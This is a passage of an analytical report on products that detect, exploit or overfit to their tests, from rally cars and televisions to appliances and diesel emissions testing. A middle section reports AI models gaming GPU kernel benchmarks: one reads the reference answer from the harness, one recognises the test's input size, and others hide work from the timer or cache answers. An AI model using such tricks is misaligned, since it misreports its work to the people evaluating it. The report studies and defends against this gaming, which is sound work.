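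The amount pumped was working as a cue. The check for overfitting is to vary the demand, and changing the amount barely does that, because pumping six gallons is hardly more difficult than pumping five. There is also no reason for a worn or badly adjusted meter to be accurate only at the amounts inspectors draw. A pump generally can't predict when a customer will stop, so the delivery presumably fell behind the display and caught up at the tested amounts.

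### A restrictor that moved back when dismantled

A design can detect a test without software. Rally cars in 1995 had to carry a restrictor, a narrow ring that limits the air entering the turbocharger and so the engine's power. On the Toyota team's cars, a hose held by three clips covered the restrictor. According to RallySport Magazine, tightening one of the clips with a special tool pulled the restrictor outwards against a spring, opening a 5 mm gap so that extra air could reach the engine without passing through the restrictor. The last clip then clamped the restrictor in that position.

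To examine the restrictor, an inspector had to undo the clips. This released the clamp, and the spring pushed the restrictor back to its legal position, so the dismantled parts showed nothing irregular. Motor Sport puts the gain at about 25% more air, or 50 horsepower. A scrutineer found the device at the Rally Catalunya. The sport's governing body, the FIA, excluded the team from the 1995 championship and suspended it for 12 months.

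This seems better described as detection. It could also be called exploiting the test setup, because dismantling was part of the inspection procedure and produced the legal reading, but the inspector only released a spring that was already part of the car. Checking for air leaks with the hose still clamped would have tested what the inspector wanted to know without giving the cue (loosened clips).

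### Televisions and the test film

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, noticed in 2015 that the power use of some televisions dropped sharply within the first minute of the official energy test. The test plays a standard ten-minute film with unusually short scenes. A feature in Samsung and LG sets dimmed the screen when it detected rapid motion and frequent cuts.

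NRDC and a consultancy, Ecos Research, made a second film with more typical scene lengths and compared it with the official test film. On the LG set they tested, dimming cut power by 58% during the official film and 13% during theirs, according to NRDC's *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected*. If the set needed 100 watts without dimming, it would use 42 watts in the test and 87 watts in front of a typical viewer. The difference was smaller for Samsung.

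This is a good example of changing the suspected cue, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. Samsung denied cheating and said the feature responded to many kinds of fast-moving content (NRDC's *Does VW "Cheatergate" Testing Issue Apply to Some of Our Televisions, Too?*). MESA, an entertainment-industry association, reported that LG said it had followed "both the letter and spirit" of the test procedure. The 13% saving on ordinary content partly supports the companies, since a feature that recognised only the official film would have saved nothing on other content.

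Testing with films that have gradually longer scenes would help show whether the feature detects the test. If the saving shrank smoothly as the scenes got longer, the feature would look like an ordinary function that happens to suit the test unusually well. If the saving suddenly disappeared just beyond the test film's scene length, that would look more like detection.

NRDC also found that most recent Samsung, LG and Vizio sets switched off their energy-saving features when the owner changed the main picture setting. One Samsung model used 142 kWh a year with the test film, 228 with automatic brightness control off, and 329 with the dimming feature off as well. Because the official test used the default setting, a changed setting reliably showed that the set was not being tested, but NRDC thought the likely motive was a brighter picture. It said the practices "smack of bad-faith conduct"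 but might not be illegal.

### An engine measured cold

Formula One's 2026 rules limit an engine's compression ratio to 16:1, down from 18:1. The ratio compares the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom with the volume when it is at the top, and a higher ratio gives more power. If the piston sweeps a volume $V_s$ and leaves a space $V_c$ above it at the top, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{V_s + V_c}{V_c} = 1 + \frac{V_s}{V_c}.$$

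The remaining space is $V_s/15$ at 16:1 and $V_s/17$ at 18:1, so an engine that passed at 16:1 would need to lose only about 12% of that space to reach the old limit of 18:1.

Inspectors measured the engine's compression ratio at ambient temperature. Before the season, rival manufacturers believed that Mercedes' engine met the limit when cold but exceeded it when running, although the ratio normally falls a little as an engine warms up. They estimated the advantage at 10 to 13 horsepower. Mercedes' team principal, Toto Wolff, said it was two or three, according to Autosport's *Why both sides have a case in F1's engine row*.

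Mercedes has not confirmed how its engine works. One theory is that parts expand with heat and shrink the space above the piston. Another is that a side chamber adds to the volume when the engine is cold, but the narrow channel leading to it becomes blocked when the engine runs. Expansion would raise the compression ratio smoothly with temperature, so the engine would simply meet the limit under the test's conditions and not under others, while a channel that closes at a certain point would act more like a switch.

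Measuring an engine's compression ratio at several temperatures could help distinguish the two. The FIA worked with the manufacturers to develop a method for measuring how the ratio changes between ambient and operating conditions, and from 1 June 2026 it required engines to comply both cold and at 130 °C. Noble's *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* reported that Mercedes was adamant it would pass and that its form would not change.

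However, passing the hot test is weak evidence. Bernie Collins, a former Formula One strategist, pointed out in PlanetF1's *Bernie Collins questions FIA compression ratio test as engine temperature gap emerges* that engines reach 350 to 400 °C. If the channel closes only under the pressure of a running engine, heating a stationary one may not close it. Nugnes (2026), in *Nel 2027 niente doppia camera Mercedes?*, also reports that inspectors let the cylinder head cool before measuring it, because they could not work on the hot engine without burning themselves, and that a tolerance allowed readings up to 16.7:1.

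The two sides also disagreed about what the test was meant to represent. One article of the rules limited the ratio as measured at ambient temperature, and another required cars to comply with all the rules at all times during a competition. If the limit applies only to a cold engine, the engine complied and there is no gap to explain. The FIA's Nikolas Tombazis told Autosport that keeping the ratio at 16:1 had been a core objective, but that the wording left ways around it (*FIA's engine compromise*). The four checks can show how an engine's behaviour changes with temperature, but they can't settle which temperature the limit should apply to.

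### What the appliance tests found

ANTICSS, an EU project on household appliances, applied this kind of checking to products on sale. The team collected 39 suspicious cases, partly by consulting experts, and analysed 18 of them. Laboratories tested 24 models by the standard method and by modified methods that slightly changed only the suspect conditions. The team then looked for unexplained differences between the results that were larger than the tolerances EU authorities use in official checks.

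Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) distinguishes circumvention, which improves results only in the test situation, from jeopardy effects, which can also occur in real life, but only in theory or very rarely. It calls a tested model with a jeopardy effect "borderline to circumvention".

Six of the 24 models showed some such behaviour, one of them circumvention and five borderline. The team had deliberately chosen suspicious models, so a quarter is not an estimate for appliances in general. These are four of the six:

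| Product | Standard test | Modified test | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 16 place settings | 12 place settings | Circumvention |
| Oven | 71 litres | 62 litres | Borderline |
| Refrigerator | 169 kWh a year | 186 kWh a year | Borderline |
| Washing machine | 0.55 kWh for 5 kg | 0.95 kWh for 6 kg | Borderline |

The dishwasher's manufacturer told laboratories, but not customers, to remove a rack and rearrange other accessories. With the machine as supplied, energy use per place setting was 29% higher. The oven gained its extra volume because its user manual included a yoghurt recipe that required the cook to take out the shelf guides. This made the guides officially inessential, so the laboratory had to measure the oven without them. Both products exploited the test procedure, but the project classifies them differently because any customer could, in principle, follow the yoghurt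 recipe.

The refrigerator turned off its display after 24 hours without a door opening. The standard test never opens the door, so the display stayed off throughout. This saves energy while the owners are on holiday, but in a normal week the display is on. Including the display's energy use would have moved the refrigerator from class A+++ to A++.

The washing machine is harder to classify. It used 73% more energy for 6 kg of laundry than for 5 kg, then gradually less as the load rose to 10 kg, where it used 0.81 kWh. The standard test uses exactly 5 kg and 10 kg for this machine. According to Oeko-Institut, the machine may be efficient around those loads, which would benefit some customers, or a sensor may recognise the exact test load. Running it at 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 kg would probably settle the question, because a customer's laundry almost never weighs exactly 5 kg.

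In eco mode, one oven stayed at its set temperature of about 190 °C for only some 20 minutes of a 54-minute energy measurement, then cooled to 89 °C. The temperature recovered after someone opened the door to begin the next part of the test. The team could not tell whether opening the door or a timer caused the recovery. Leaving the door shut for longer would show which it was.

The project also found products that did nothing wrong. It varied the laboratory's ambient conditions and found no sign that the tested washing machines and tumble driers recognised them. One television dimmed during the standard film, from about 95 to 85 watts, but its manufacturer declared 110 watts and so got no benefit on the label.

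The project acknowledges that nobody had shown that the modified methods give repeatable results, or that those results are strictly comparable with the standard ones. An authority therefore could not use the methods to prove a violation, though a jump as large as the washing machine's is hard to explain by measurement error.

### Timers, thresholds and circuits that sense things

Some designs, such as the timer in the Fiat 500X, remain ambiguous after all four checks. Repeating the official test cycle without stopping the engine would show whether emissions change at a fixed moment regardless of how the car is moving. A timer with a legitimate purpose could also cause such a change, so the investigator also has to consider how long the timer runs.

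As a rough illustration, suppose legitimate time limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 60 minutes. About 9% of them would expire within the five minutes after a 20-minute test, whereas nearly all timers meant to outlast the test might do so. A timer meant to outlast the test would then be about 11 times as likely as a legitimate one to expire in that window. But if the investigator searches through a hundred legitimate timers, about nine will expire in it by chance. A match is therefore much stronger evidence if the investigator already had a reason to look at that timer, for example because it controls NOx.

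A temperature threshold is also difficult because temperature can be both a cue and a real physical demand. An investigator can separate the two by feeding the control unit a false reading. If the air is at 25 °C and the car pollutes more when the sensor reports 5 °C, the software is reducing emission control in response to the reading. This result doesn't show whether the software was designed to cheat or to protect the engine, because either design could produce it.

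The reverse experiment is more useful. If the air is at 5 °C but the software receives a reading of 25 °C, it should keep emission control at full strength, and the investigator can see whether this harms the engine. Unstable combustion might appear quickly, but deposits could take thousands of kilometres to form, so a short trial without trouble would not prove that the threshold was unnecessary.

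A design can detect a test without any intent to do so. Ofria's self-copying programs, for example, evolved to stop copying in the test environment. But sensing the surroundings isn't always detecting the test. Layzell's evolved radio responded to a nearby hand, which can at first look like a reaction to a test cue.

Transmitting a radio signal at a different frequency could show whether the circuit is detecting or exploiting the setup. If its output follows the new frequency, the surroundings are supplying the oscillation and the circuit is exploiting the setup. A circuit that detected the radio signal and used it only as a trigger would keep oscillating at its own frequency.

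### Does intent belong in the definition?

Rule-makers differ on whether to look at a design's intent or its outcome. EU ecodesign regulations since 2019 have banned products "designed to be able to detect they are being tested" that then change their performance "with the aim of" getting a better result. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, instead describes circumvention by its outcome, which is false and misleading information for regulators and consumers (ECOS's *Addressing circumvention of ecodesign and energy label requirements* (2018)). Formula One's new wording covers both intent and outcome by banning any component that is "designed or functions" to raise the compression ratio above the limit in operation.

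There is a good argument for including intent in the definition, because a rule based only on better test results could penalise a refrigerator for usefully saving power while its owner is away. The English High Court's purpose test for defeat devices deals with the same problem in diesel cars. But manufacturers often control the documents that would show intent, and an evolutionary search has no intentions. A definition that required intent would therefore exclude Ofria's evolved programs, even though they detected their test.

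It seems better to define the three mechanisms without reference to intent and to consider intent when deciding on blame. An engineer needs to know the mechanism to make a repair. Removing the rule about 20.0 °C would let the switching heater's owner keep it in efficient mode all the time, but without the fast mode. The bench-warmed heater has no such rule, so its designer has to find a real source of the missing performance or build the helpful part of the setup into the product, as a resistor could have replaced Layzell's oscilloscope. The narrow heater needs a burner and fan that work over a wider range.

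These repairs are the same whether the fault came from fraud, carelessness or an automatic search. In the fuel pump case, a prosecutor told the Christian Science Monitor that quite possibly no one at the stations knew their pumps were giving short measure. Customers still received too little petrol, and the pumps still needed correct chips.

A mechanism can be evidence of intent without showing whose intent it was. A spring and clamp that hide an air gap whenever someone dismantles a restrictor have no obvious innocent use. But the FIA's president, Max Mosley, said there was no reason to suppose that the Toyota Motor Company had known about the device, and nothing to suggest that the drivers had. The drivers still lost their results, because excluding an illegal car automatically excludes its driver, but the 12-month suspension applied to the team.

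## Do AI design systems produce designs that fool physical tests?

AI systems have repeatedly written computer programs that looked fast on a real chip only because of how they were timed or checked. There is much less evidence of this for physical objects such as antennas, proteins and new materials, and the best-known dispute in that area was about how researchers interpreted their own measurements.

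### What each route requires

A designer can exploit a test setup or overfit to a test without understanding the test. It needs many scored trials, and a flaw or a narrow range of conditions for those trials to find. The evolved circuits of the 1990s came about in this way. Very little feedback is enough. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that a search can inflate its score even if it learns only whether each new design beat the old one. (The proof assumes that a design can behave differently on different test cases.)

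Deliberate detection requires knowledge of the test and a way to build in a switch that changes the design's behaviour when it is tested. A blind search can find such a switch, as happened with Ofria's self-copying programs, but only if the switch is simple enough to arise by chance. Suppose a program has to recognise a test by two exact 32-bit numbers, such as the height and width of a table of data. A random guess would be right about once in $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ tries. A nearly right guess gives no advantage, so selection can't guide the search towards the answer. A language model that has read the test's specification can copy both numbers into one line of code on its first attempt.

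The design itself also has to sense the cue and change its behaviour. A program can read the size of its input, and a car has sensors and a computer. A wire antenna or a ceramic powder has neither, so it could exploit a setup or overfit to a test but could hardly detect one. (Whether language models themselves behave differently under evaluation is a separate subject.)

### A stopwatch on a real chip

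Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that does one calculation on a GPU. Fast kernels save a lot of money and few engineers can write them, so several companies have AI systems write them.

The usual test compares a new kernel with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard library for AI software. A testing program, called the harness, checks that both give the same answers on sample data and then times them. The score is the speedup, which is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time. KernelBench, the most widely used collection of these tests, has 250 problems.

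These designs are software, so nobody manufactures them and every copy is identical. But their timing is a physical measurement made on hardware, and the test setup includes the chip's memory, its work queues and the harness.

In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, which combined language models with evolutionary search. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders could not reproduce them, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to a TechCrunch report preserved in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A copy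 of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* adds that the system could find other exploits. The company apologised, tightened its evaluation harness and promised a revised paper.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes another AI system for writing kernels, explains how a memory flaw can have this effect. KernelBench's harness ran the reference program immediately before the new kernel, and the kernel received the same piece of memory that the reference program had used for its answer. Suppose the answer is a list of 1,000 numbers and the kernel computes only the first 100. The other 900 places still hold the reference program's correct numbers, so the kernel passes after doing a tenth of the work. This exploit works only in the test, because in real use there is no reference answer in memory.

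METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3, when asked for a fast kernel, wrote code that searched the running test harness for the correct answer and returned it. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference answer's memory occupied until the check is over, so that no kernel can be allocated that memory and return the answer left in it.

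### Real speedups on badly set problems

In a September 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an AI system on 200 KernelBench problems and got an average speedup of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when they excluded the problems they judged flawed.

Some of the excluded results came from kernels that didn't exploit the test. One problem ends by applying softmax to a list with a single number in it. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the result is always 1, whatever the input. The AI-written kernel returns that constant and runs 124 times as fast as the reference. Its answer is correct for every possible input, so it doesn't detect, exploit or overfit to the test. In another case, the reference multiplied matrices inefficiently, and a sensible kernel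 was 51 times as fast.

Auditors can disagree about such cases. Lange and colleagues excluded a problem about GELU, a function common in language models, because its reference program is inefficient. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel for the same problem as a genuine success. The reference sends seven separate jobs to the GPU, while the kernel does everything in one pass. The kernel is 8.5 times as fast, uses about half the memory and passes all the paper's extra checks. Both judgements seem reasonable. The kernel is good, but the 8.5 probably overstates what a practitioner would gain, because the baseline did not use PyTorch's mode for merging such steps automatically.

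Lange and colleagues also found ordinary overfitting. They optimised kernels for one input size and then tested them on others. The kernels lost much of their advantage on two simple tasks but kept it on a more complex one, a block of an image-recognition network.

### Kernels that recognise their test

Zhang and colleagues describe a much clearer case of detection. One KernelBench problem asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The test applies it to a table of 4,096 × 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. None is negative, so the correct output is the table itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the table has this size. If it does, the kernel returns the table unchanged, for a 374-fold speedup. For any other size, it computes ReLU properly.

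The switch would also hide the shortcut from anyone who tried tables of other sizes, because the kernel does the computation for those. Zhang and colleagues exposed the shortcut by keeping the size the same and making all the numbers negative.

GPT-5.5 arrived at this without any search. It received the problem, including the code that generates the test data, but no feedback on its programs. Zhang and colleagues kept the fastest correct program from five attempts. They later audited 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under their stricter rules and found four more that exploited the test. After they removed the test data from the model's instructions and had the kernels written again, none of the four tricks still worked.

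Under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which makes its kernels slower than PyTorch on average. Gaming explains only a small part of the drop. Most of it came from letting the reference program use a fast mode of the chip that practitioners normally switch on. Some kernels also failed the extra checks for reasons other than gaming. One was overfitted to the standard data, a mistake that a hurried human programmer could easily have made. It computed a variance with the textbook formula $E[X^2] - (E[X])^2$, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers and so magnifies rounding errors. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard data and 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

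Gallego tested models that do get scores. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for an Apple chip, on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model saw the best kernel so far with its test results and proposed a new one, and the loop kept whichever scored higher. Gallego then ran each final kernel in a setting not measured during the search. Of the 53 kernels that had clearly improved on the test, 16 (30%) did not keep that improvement in the new setting.

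| What went wrong | Kernels | Example: speedup on the test | Same kernel, unseen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the tested setting, slow elsewhere | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers outside the tested settings | 2 | 36.5 | wrong answer |
| Method suited only to the test's data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Chip already at its limit in the unseen setting | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The kernel in the top row has a special fast path for when the parameter $d$ is 2, which is labeled "the benchmark case" in the model's notes. When $d = 3$, it is slower than the kernel the search started from.

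Gallego treats such branches as gaming, while Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write special versions for particular sizes, as human engineers often do. They differ partly because Gallego's tasks explicitly asked for a kernel that handles all settings. A user with $d = 2$ also gets the full benefit of such a branch. By contrast, the ReLU shortcut gives wrong answers even at the tested size if the data contain a negative number. One of the nine kernels in the top row has no branch. In that kernel, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine in a way that doubled the speed in the tested mode but cut it to a third in the other, which is ordinary overfitting.

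An accident in Gallego's study gives the best evidence that reading the specification matters. The instructions for three tasks mentioned the setting that he meant to keep hidden. In four cases, a model wrote a separate branch for that setting, and the kernel passed the final check with a large speedup. When Gallego removed only the mention and repeated the runs, all four branches disappeared. For one of these tasks, GPT-5.5's original kernel had run 2.31 times as fast as the starting program in the hidden setting, but the kernel from the repeated run was only 0.68 times as fast. Four cases is a small sample, though, and the overall share of kernels that passed the final check hardly changed.

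### Gaming the clock

Other kernels give correct answers but appear faster than they are. A GPU can work through several queues at once, and KernelBench's harness timed only the main one. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model by rewarding it for fast kernels. At first, 82 of its 250 kernels put their work in another queue, where it was not timed. The apparent overall speedup was 18-fold.

Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) report in *SOL-ExecBench* that they saw more elaborate versions when they ran AI agents on 235 problems of their own. Some kernels returned a placeholder that did its calculation only when the harness compared it with the right answer, so the timed runs contained no work. Others stored the answer during the correctness check and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. One kernel recorded its work for the GPU to replay. The recording pass computed the correct answer,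 but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. The empty recording could easily have been a bug that happened to score well, since it arose because one software library had no information about which queue another was using.

GPU MODE (2026), a community that runs kernel contests, analyzed a submission that exploited how the test harness averaged run times. The harness timed 15 jobs and divided the total by 15. An AI agent's program merged them into one large job. The program's kernel takes about 19.5 microseconds to start regardless of workload, so merging the jobs saves 14 of the 15 starts.

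| Test case | Time for one job alone | Time for the merged job | Time the harness reported | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.07 µs | not used | not applicable | 1.0 |
| 2 | 39.23 µs | 345.98 µs | 23.07 µs | 1.70 |
| 3 | 21.34 µs | 126.98 µs | 8.47 µs | 2.52 |
| 4 | 18.75 µs | 72.51 µs | 4.83 µs | 3.88 |

The program did not use the trick in case 1, where merging would have saved only about 7% per job. In the other cases, a user with 15 jobs ready at once would save time, but a user with one job would still wait 39 microseconds in case 2, not 23.

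In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an AI agent that signs itself Twinkle gives a first-hand account of another contest entry. Its program, which relied on cached results, led a leaderboard at 1,203 microseconds, nearly six times as fast as the runner-up, until it was removed.

### How common it is, and what works

Several audits give rates, but they count different things.

| Audit | What it counted | Share |
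|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | AI-written kernels that used the timing loophole | 82 of 250 (32.8%) |
| Gallego | improved kernels whose gain did not carry over | 16 of 53 (30%) |
| Lin and colleagues | agents' submissions flagged for gaming | 14.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | fast kernels that still gamed the stricter test | 4 of 453 (0.9%) |

A model trained directly on the score had the highest rate, and models that got no feedback had the lowest, though the test used for the latter had already removed many gamed kernels. One would expect this pattern if selection drives the problem, but differences between the tests could also produce it.

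In live contests with both human and AI participants, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found 4,889 hacked submissions among 141,800 (3.45%) before they introduced a screening system, and 0.37% afterwards (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*). Such figures leave out tricks that nobody noticed. KernelBench's developers warn in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* that new exploits appear whenever they patch the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers had to screen gamed kernels out of Sakana's archive of about 30,000 before they could compare their system with it.

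A kernel can also pass a test without exploiting it and still be unsafe to use. In *KernelArmor* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 optimized kernels for speed alone over eight rounds. Only 12 of 77 runs ended with a kernel that an automatic checker could verify as free of certain memory and timing errors. Many of the rest may be fine, since a kernel that can't be verified isn't necessarily faulty. But one kernel with a 6.4-fold speedup was definitely faulty, because one of its counters overflows when the input has $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) rows.

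Most of the successful kernels in Gallego's study were real improvements, with 37 of the 53 keeping their gains in the unseen setting. On one cryptographic task, models found speedups of 4.8 to 27 times that held up when the calculation moved to a different number system. Lange and colleagues report gains of up to 2.5 times on their stricter benchmark, with model fees of about $5 per kernel. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won a contest that judged agent-written kernels for correctness and speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

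### Why physical objects are different

AI systems that design physical objects often optimise against a simulation or a trained predictor, and engineers run the physical test only on the finalists, because making physical objects is slow. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, or between three and four a day, whereas the GPU contests that Baslak and colleagues monitored received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day. A radio chip can take months to manufacture. A design that exploits an error in the simulation will probably fail the physical test instead of fooling it.

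NASA's evolved antennas, launched in 2006 on the three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission, are the classic success of this approach. An evolutionary search in simulation found their shape, which resembles a bent paperclip, and engineers built and measured the design before the flight. The antennas worked in orbit. Their bends follow no familiar design rule, but the physics of radio waves on a wire is well understood, so the simulation predicted well how the antennas would perform in use.

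In a more recent example, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton used a deep-learning system to lay out the metal structures on radio chips. The layouts looked so irregular that Sengupta said people could not really understand them. The manufactured chips performed well in laboratory tests, which would have exposed designs that relied on flaws in the simulator. Those tests don't show how the chips would perform over years in a phone or a radar.

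A protein designed to bind a target could pass a binding test by sticking to the equipment instead, as some peptides did in phage display when they stuck to the plastic dish. Ruling this out requires more evidence than a binding signal, such as an image of the protein bound to its target. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used electron microscopy to show an AI-designed protein attached to an influenza virus protein, in nearly the predicted position. Many other designs in such projects don't bind at all, and the test shows that they fail.

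### The A-Lab's compounds

The A-Lab is closer to a case of a physical test misleading its users. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes this system, which plans recipes with machine learning, mixes and heats powders with robots, and interprets the results itself. The abstract on QxMD reports 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets.

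The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern helps identify the compound. But different compounds can have very similar patterns, especially if they share a structure and differ only in which positions two similar metals occupy. Other chemists objected that diffraction had not identified the products unambiguously and that the claims of novelty were wrong.

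The team later re-analysed the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of the 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also remove one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. They explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

On these figures, the laboratory still made most of its target materials. Reviewers checked the re-analysis, but the same team produced it from the same diffraction patterns, so it can't settle cases where the patterns are ambiguous. A different kind of measurement, such as one that locates each element in the crystal, would be better evidence.

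The four inconclusive compounds look like errors of analysis. Nothing in the laboratory supplied part of the result, and the powders were not tuned to the X-ray machine. The training-data mistake is a separate problem that makes the system's predictions look better without affecting the powder. The A-Lab could still come to exploit its test, because it uses its own readings to choose what to try next. Over many more trials, it could come to favour recipes whose products its software misreads as successes. The correction doesn't report that this happened.

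### No product that recognises its own test

This report includes no documented example of an AI-designed physical object that detects its test. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because an object that reliably changed its behavior when tested would look like any other successful design until someone varied the test.

The ReLU kernel shows that a language model can write the switch. A product with sensors and control software, such as a car or a refrigerator, could run it. An AI system writing that software would have everything it needed to include the switch if its instructions contained the test standard and its score was the official test result.

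## Which changes to a test make it harder to pass without merit?

A product can recognise a test only if it can sense a difference between the test and ordinary use. The most direct remedy is to test in ordinary use, as the European Union has done for new car models since September 2017. Where that is impractical, a laboratory can vary its test or check the reading by a second method. Authorities can also require manufacturers to declare how a product works, and can buy the test specimens themselves. Each remedy has drawbacks, and none fully prevents all three ways of passing without merit.

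### Taking the test onto the road

In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, a car carries a portable emissions measurement system through towns, countryside and motorway traffic. The same kind of equipment revealed the Volkswagens' emissions in 2014. The European Commission had been working on the idea since 2007, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). A new model now has to pass both the road test and a laboratory test.

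A trip counts only if it lasts 90 to 120 minutes and stays within other published boundaries, which van Mensch, Cuelenaere and Ligterink (2017), in *Assessment of risks for elevated NOx emissions of diesel vehicles*, set out for the Dutch government. Two of them are:

| Condition | Normal range | Extended range |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0 to 30 °C | −7 to 0 °C and 30 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | up to 700 m | 700 to 1,300 m |

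Emissions are harder to control in the extended range, so the rules divide whatever the car emits there by 1.6.

Results also vary more on a road than in a laboratory, and the rules allow for this by multiplying the limit by a *conformity factor*. For diesels, the NOx limit is 80 mg/km. The factor was 2.1 at first, which allowed 168 mg/km on the road. It then fell to 1.43 (114 mg/km), and in September 2023 to 1.1 (88 mg/km). The Joint Research Centre says the factor allows for uncertainty in the procedure and the equipment. Such uncertainty explains a factor of 1.1 better than one of 2.1, since portable and laboratory instruments agreed to within about 10% in the American road study. At 33 °C, where measured emissions are also divided by 1.6, a car subject to the 2.1 factor could emit about 269 mg/km and still comply.

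Cars from before the RDE rules did badly on the road. The ICCT compiled real-world results for 541 diesels of the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards, and the Euro 5 cars averaged 4.1 times their limit. In a later review, the ICCT found that 85% of government tests on Euro 5 diesels exceeded a threshold above which it considers a defeat device likely. (The threshold is based on how engines should behave, so exceeding it doesn't prove that a particular car has one.)

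The Joint Research Centre road-tested 117 petrol and diesel cars between 2015 and 2023. NOx emissions from diesels that predated the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) rules reached several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the rules met the road limit.

The limit of 80 mg/km already applied to Euro 6 diesels in 2014, three years before the road test, so a stricter limit doesn't explain the improvement. But enforcement did become stricter after the Volkswagen scandal, and these data can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the test.

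### Measuring passing cars from the roadside

The Joint Research Centre followed the RDE rules in its road tests, so the results don't show how the same cars behave in other driving. Roadside remote sensing can help show this. An instrument beside the road shines a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing car and measures how much of the light the different gases absorb. The car carries no equipment and follows no prescribed trip, so its software has almost no way to detect the test.

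One remote-sensing reading covers only a moment of driving, so it reveals little about an individual car. Averages are much more reliable. IVL's *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* pooled more than 200,000 readings from Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and found that the average NOx for each make and engine family agreed well with measurements from portable on-board equipment.

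Readings from across Europe between 2013 and 2023 support the use of road tests. According to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), NOx from new diesels has fallen nearly to the level of petrol cars, and real-driving tests brought it into line with the requirements. In Edinburgh and Glasgow, average NOx fell by about 60% with the first diesels subject to real-driving emissions (RDE) tests, but most diesels built under the new rules still emitted too much. The conformity factor, which let a car emit twice its laboratory limit on the road, may account for part of this.

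Remote sensing can't replace approval tests, because it only works once many cars of a model are on the road. It is better suited to picking out models for closer inspection. IEA-AMF, an international research programme on vehicle fuels, concludes that authorities can also use it for direct enforcement if they do so properly.

### The edges of a road test

According to van Mensch and colleagues, each RDE boundary was generally meant to cover 95% of the kilometres people drive in Europe. The share of driving within all the boundaries at once is smaller. If there were five and they were independent, it would be $0.95^5$, or about 77%.

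Some of the excluded driving is ordinary. A family's summer drive across Europe, with a full car and a roof box, is outside the boundaries in several ways, and such a trip can make up 10 to 20% of the car's annual distance. Driving faster than 145 km/h, which many German business drivers regularly do, is also outside the boundaries, as is driving slowly over snow at −10 °C.

Van Mensch and colleagues warn that manufacturers might tune emission control to the boundaries of the test conditions. If a car partly or completely switched off its exhaust treatment outside those boundaries, its NOx emissions could rise to more than ten times the limit. They were describing a risk when the rules were new, not reporting a finding about particular cars.

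Published boundaries also make the test detectable. Software could rule out an RDE trip once the air is colder than −7 °C or the engine has run for more than two hours. But a manufacturer would gain much less from this than from the older devices. A timer that outlasts an RDE trip, unlike the Fiat 500X's, has to keep the clean settings on for two hours, and few drives last that long. The manufacturer would therefore still have to pay for emission controls that work in most driving.

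Van Mensch and colleagues propose extra tests outside the test boundaries to detect cars tuned to those boundaries. They accept somewhat higher emissions there, for example in proportion to the extra carbon dioxide when the engine works very hard. At a minimum, they want the car to make the best possible use of its existing equipment.

### Changing the test without notice

A laboratory can also test a product under conditions its designers did not expect. In 2015, California's regulator added unfamiliar driving cycles to its standard ones. In Europe, a test programme described by the ICCT (2019) included driving the official laboratory cycle on a track and repeating one urban lap 14 times. The programme also tested a Mercedes C200 in the laboratory with the air conditioning on, more realistic resistance from the rollers and different preparation before the test.

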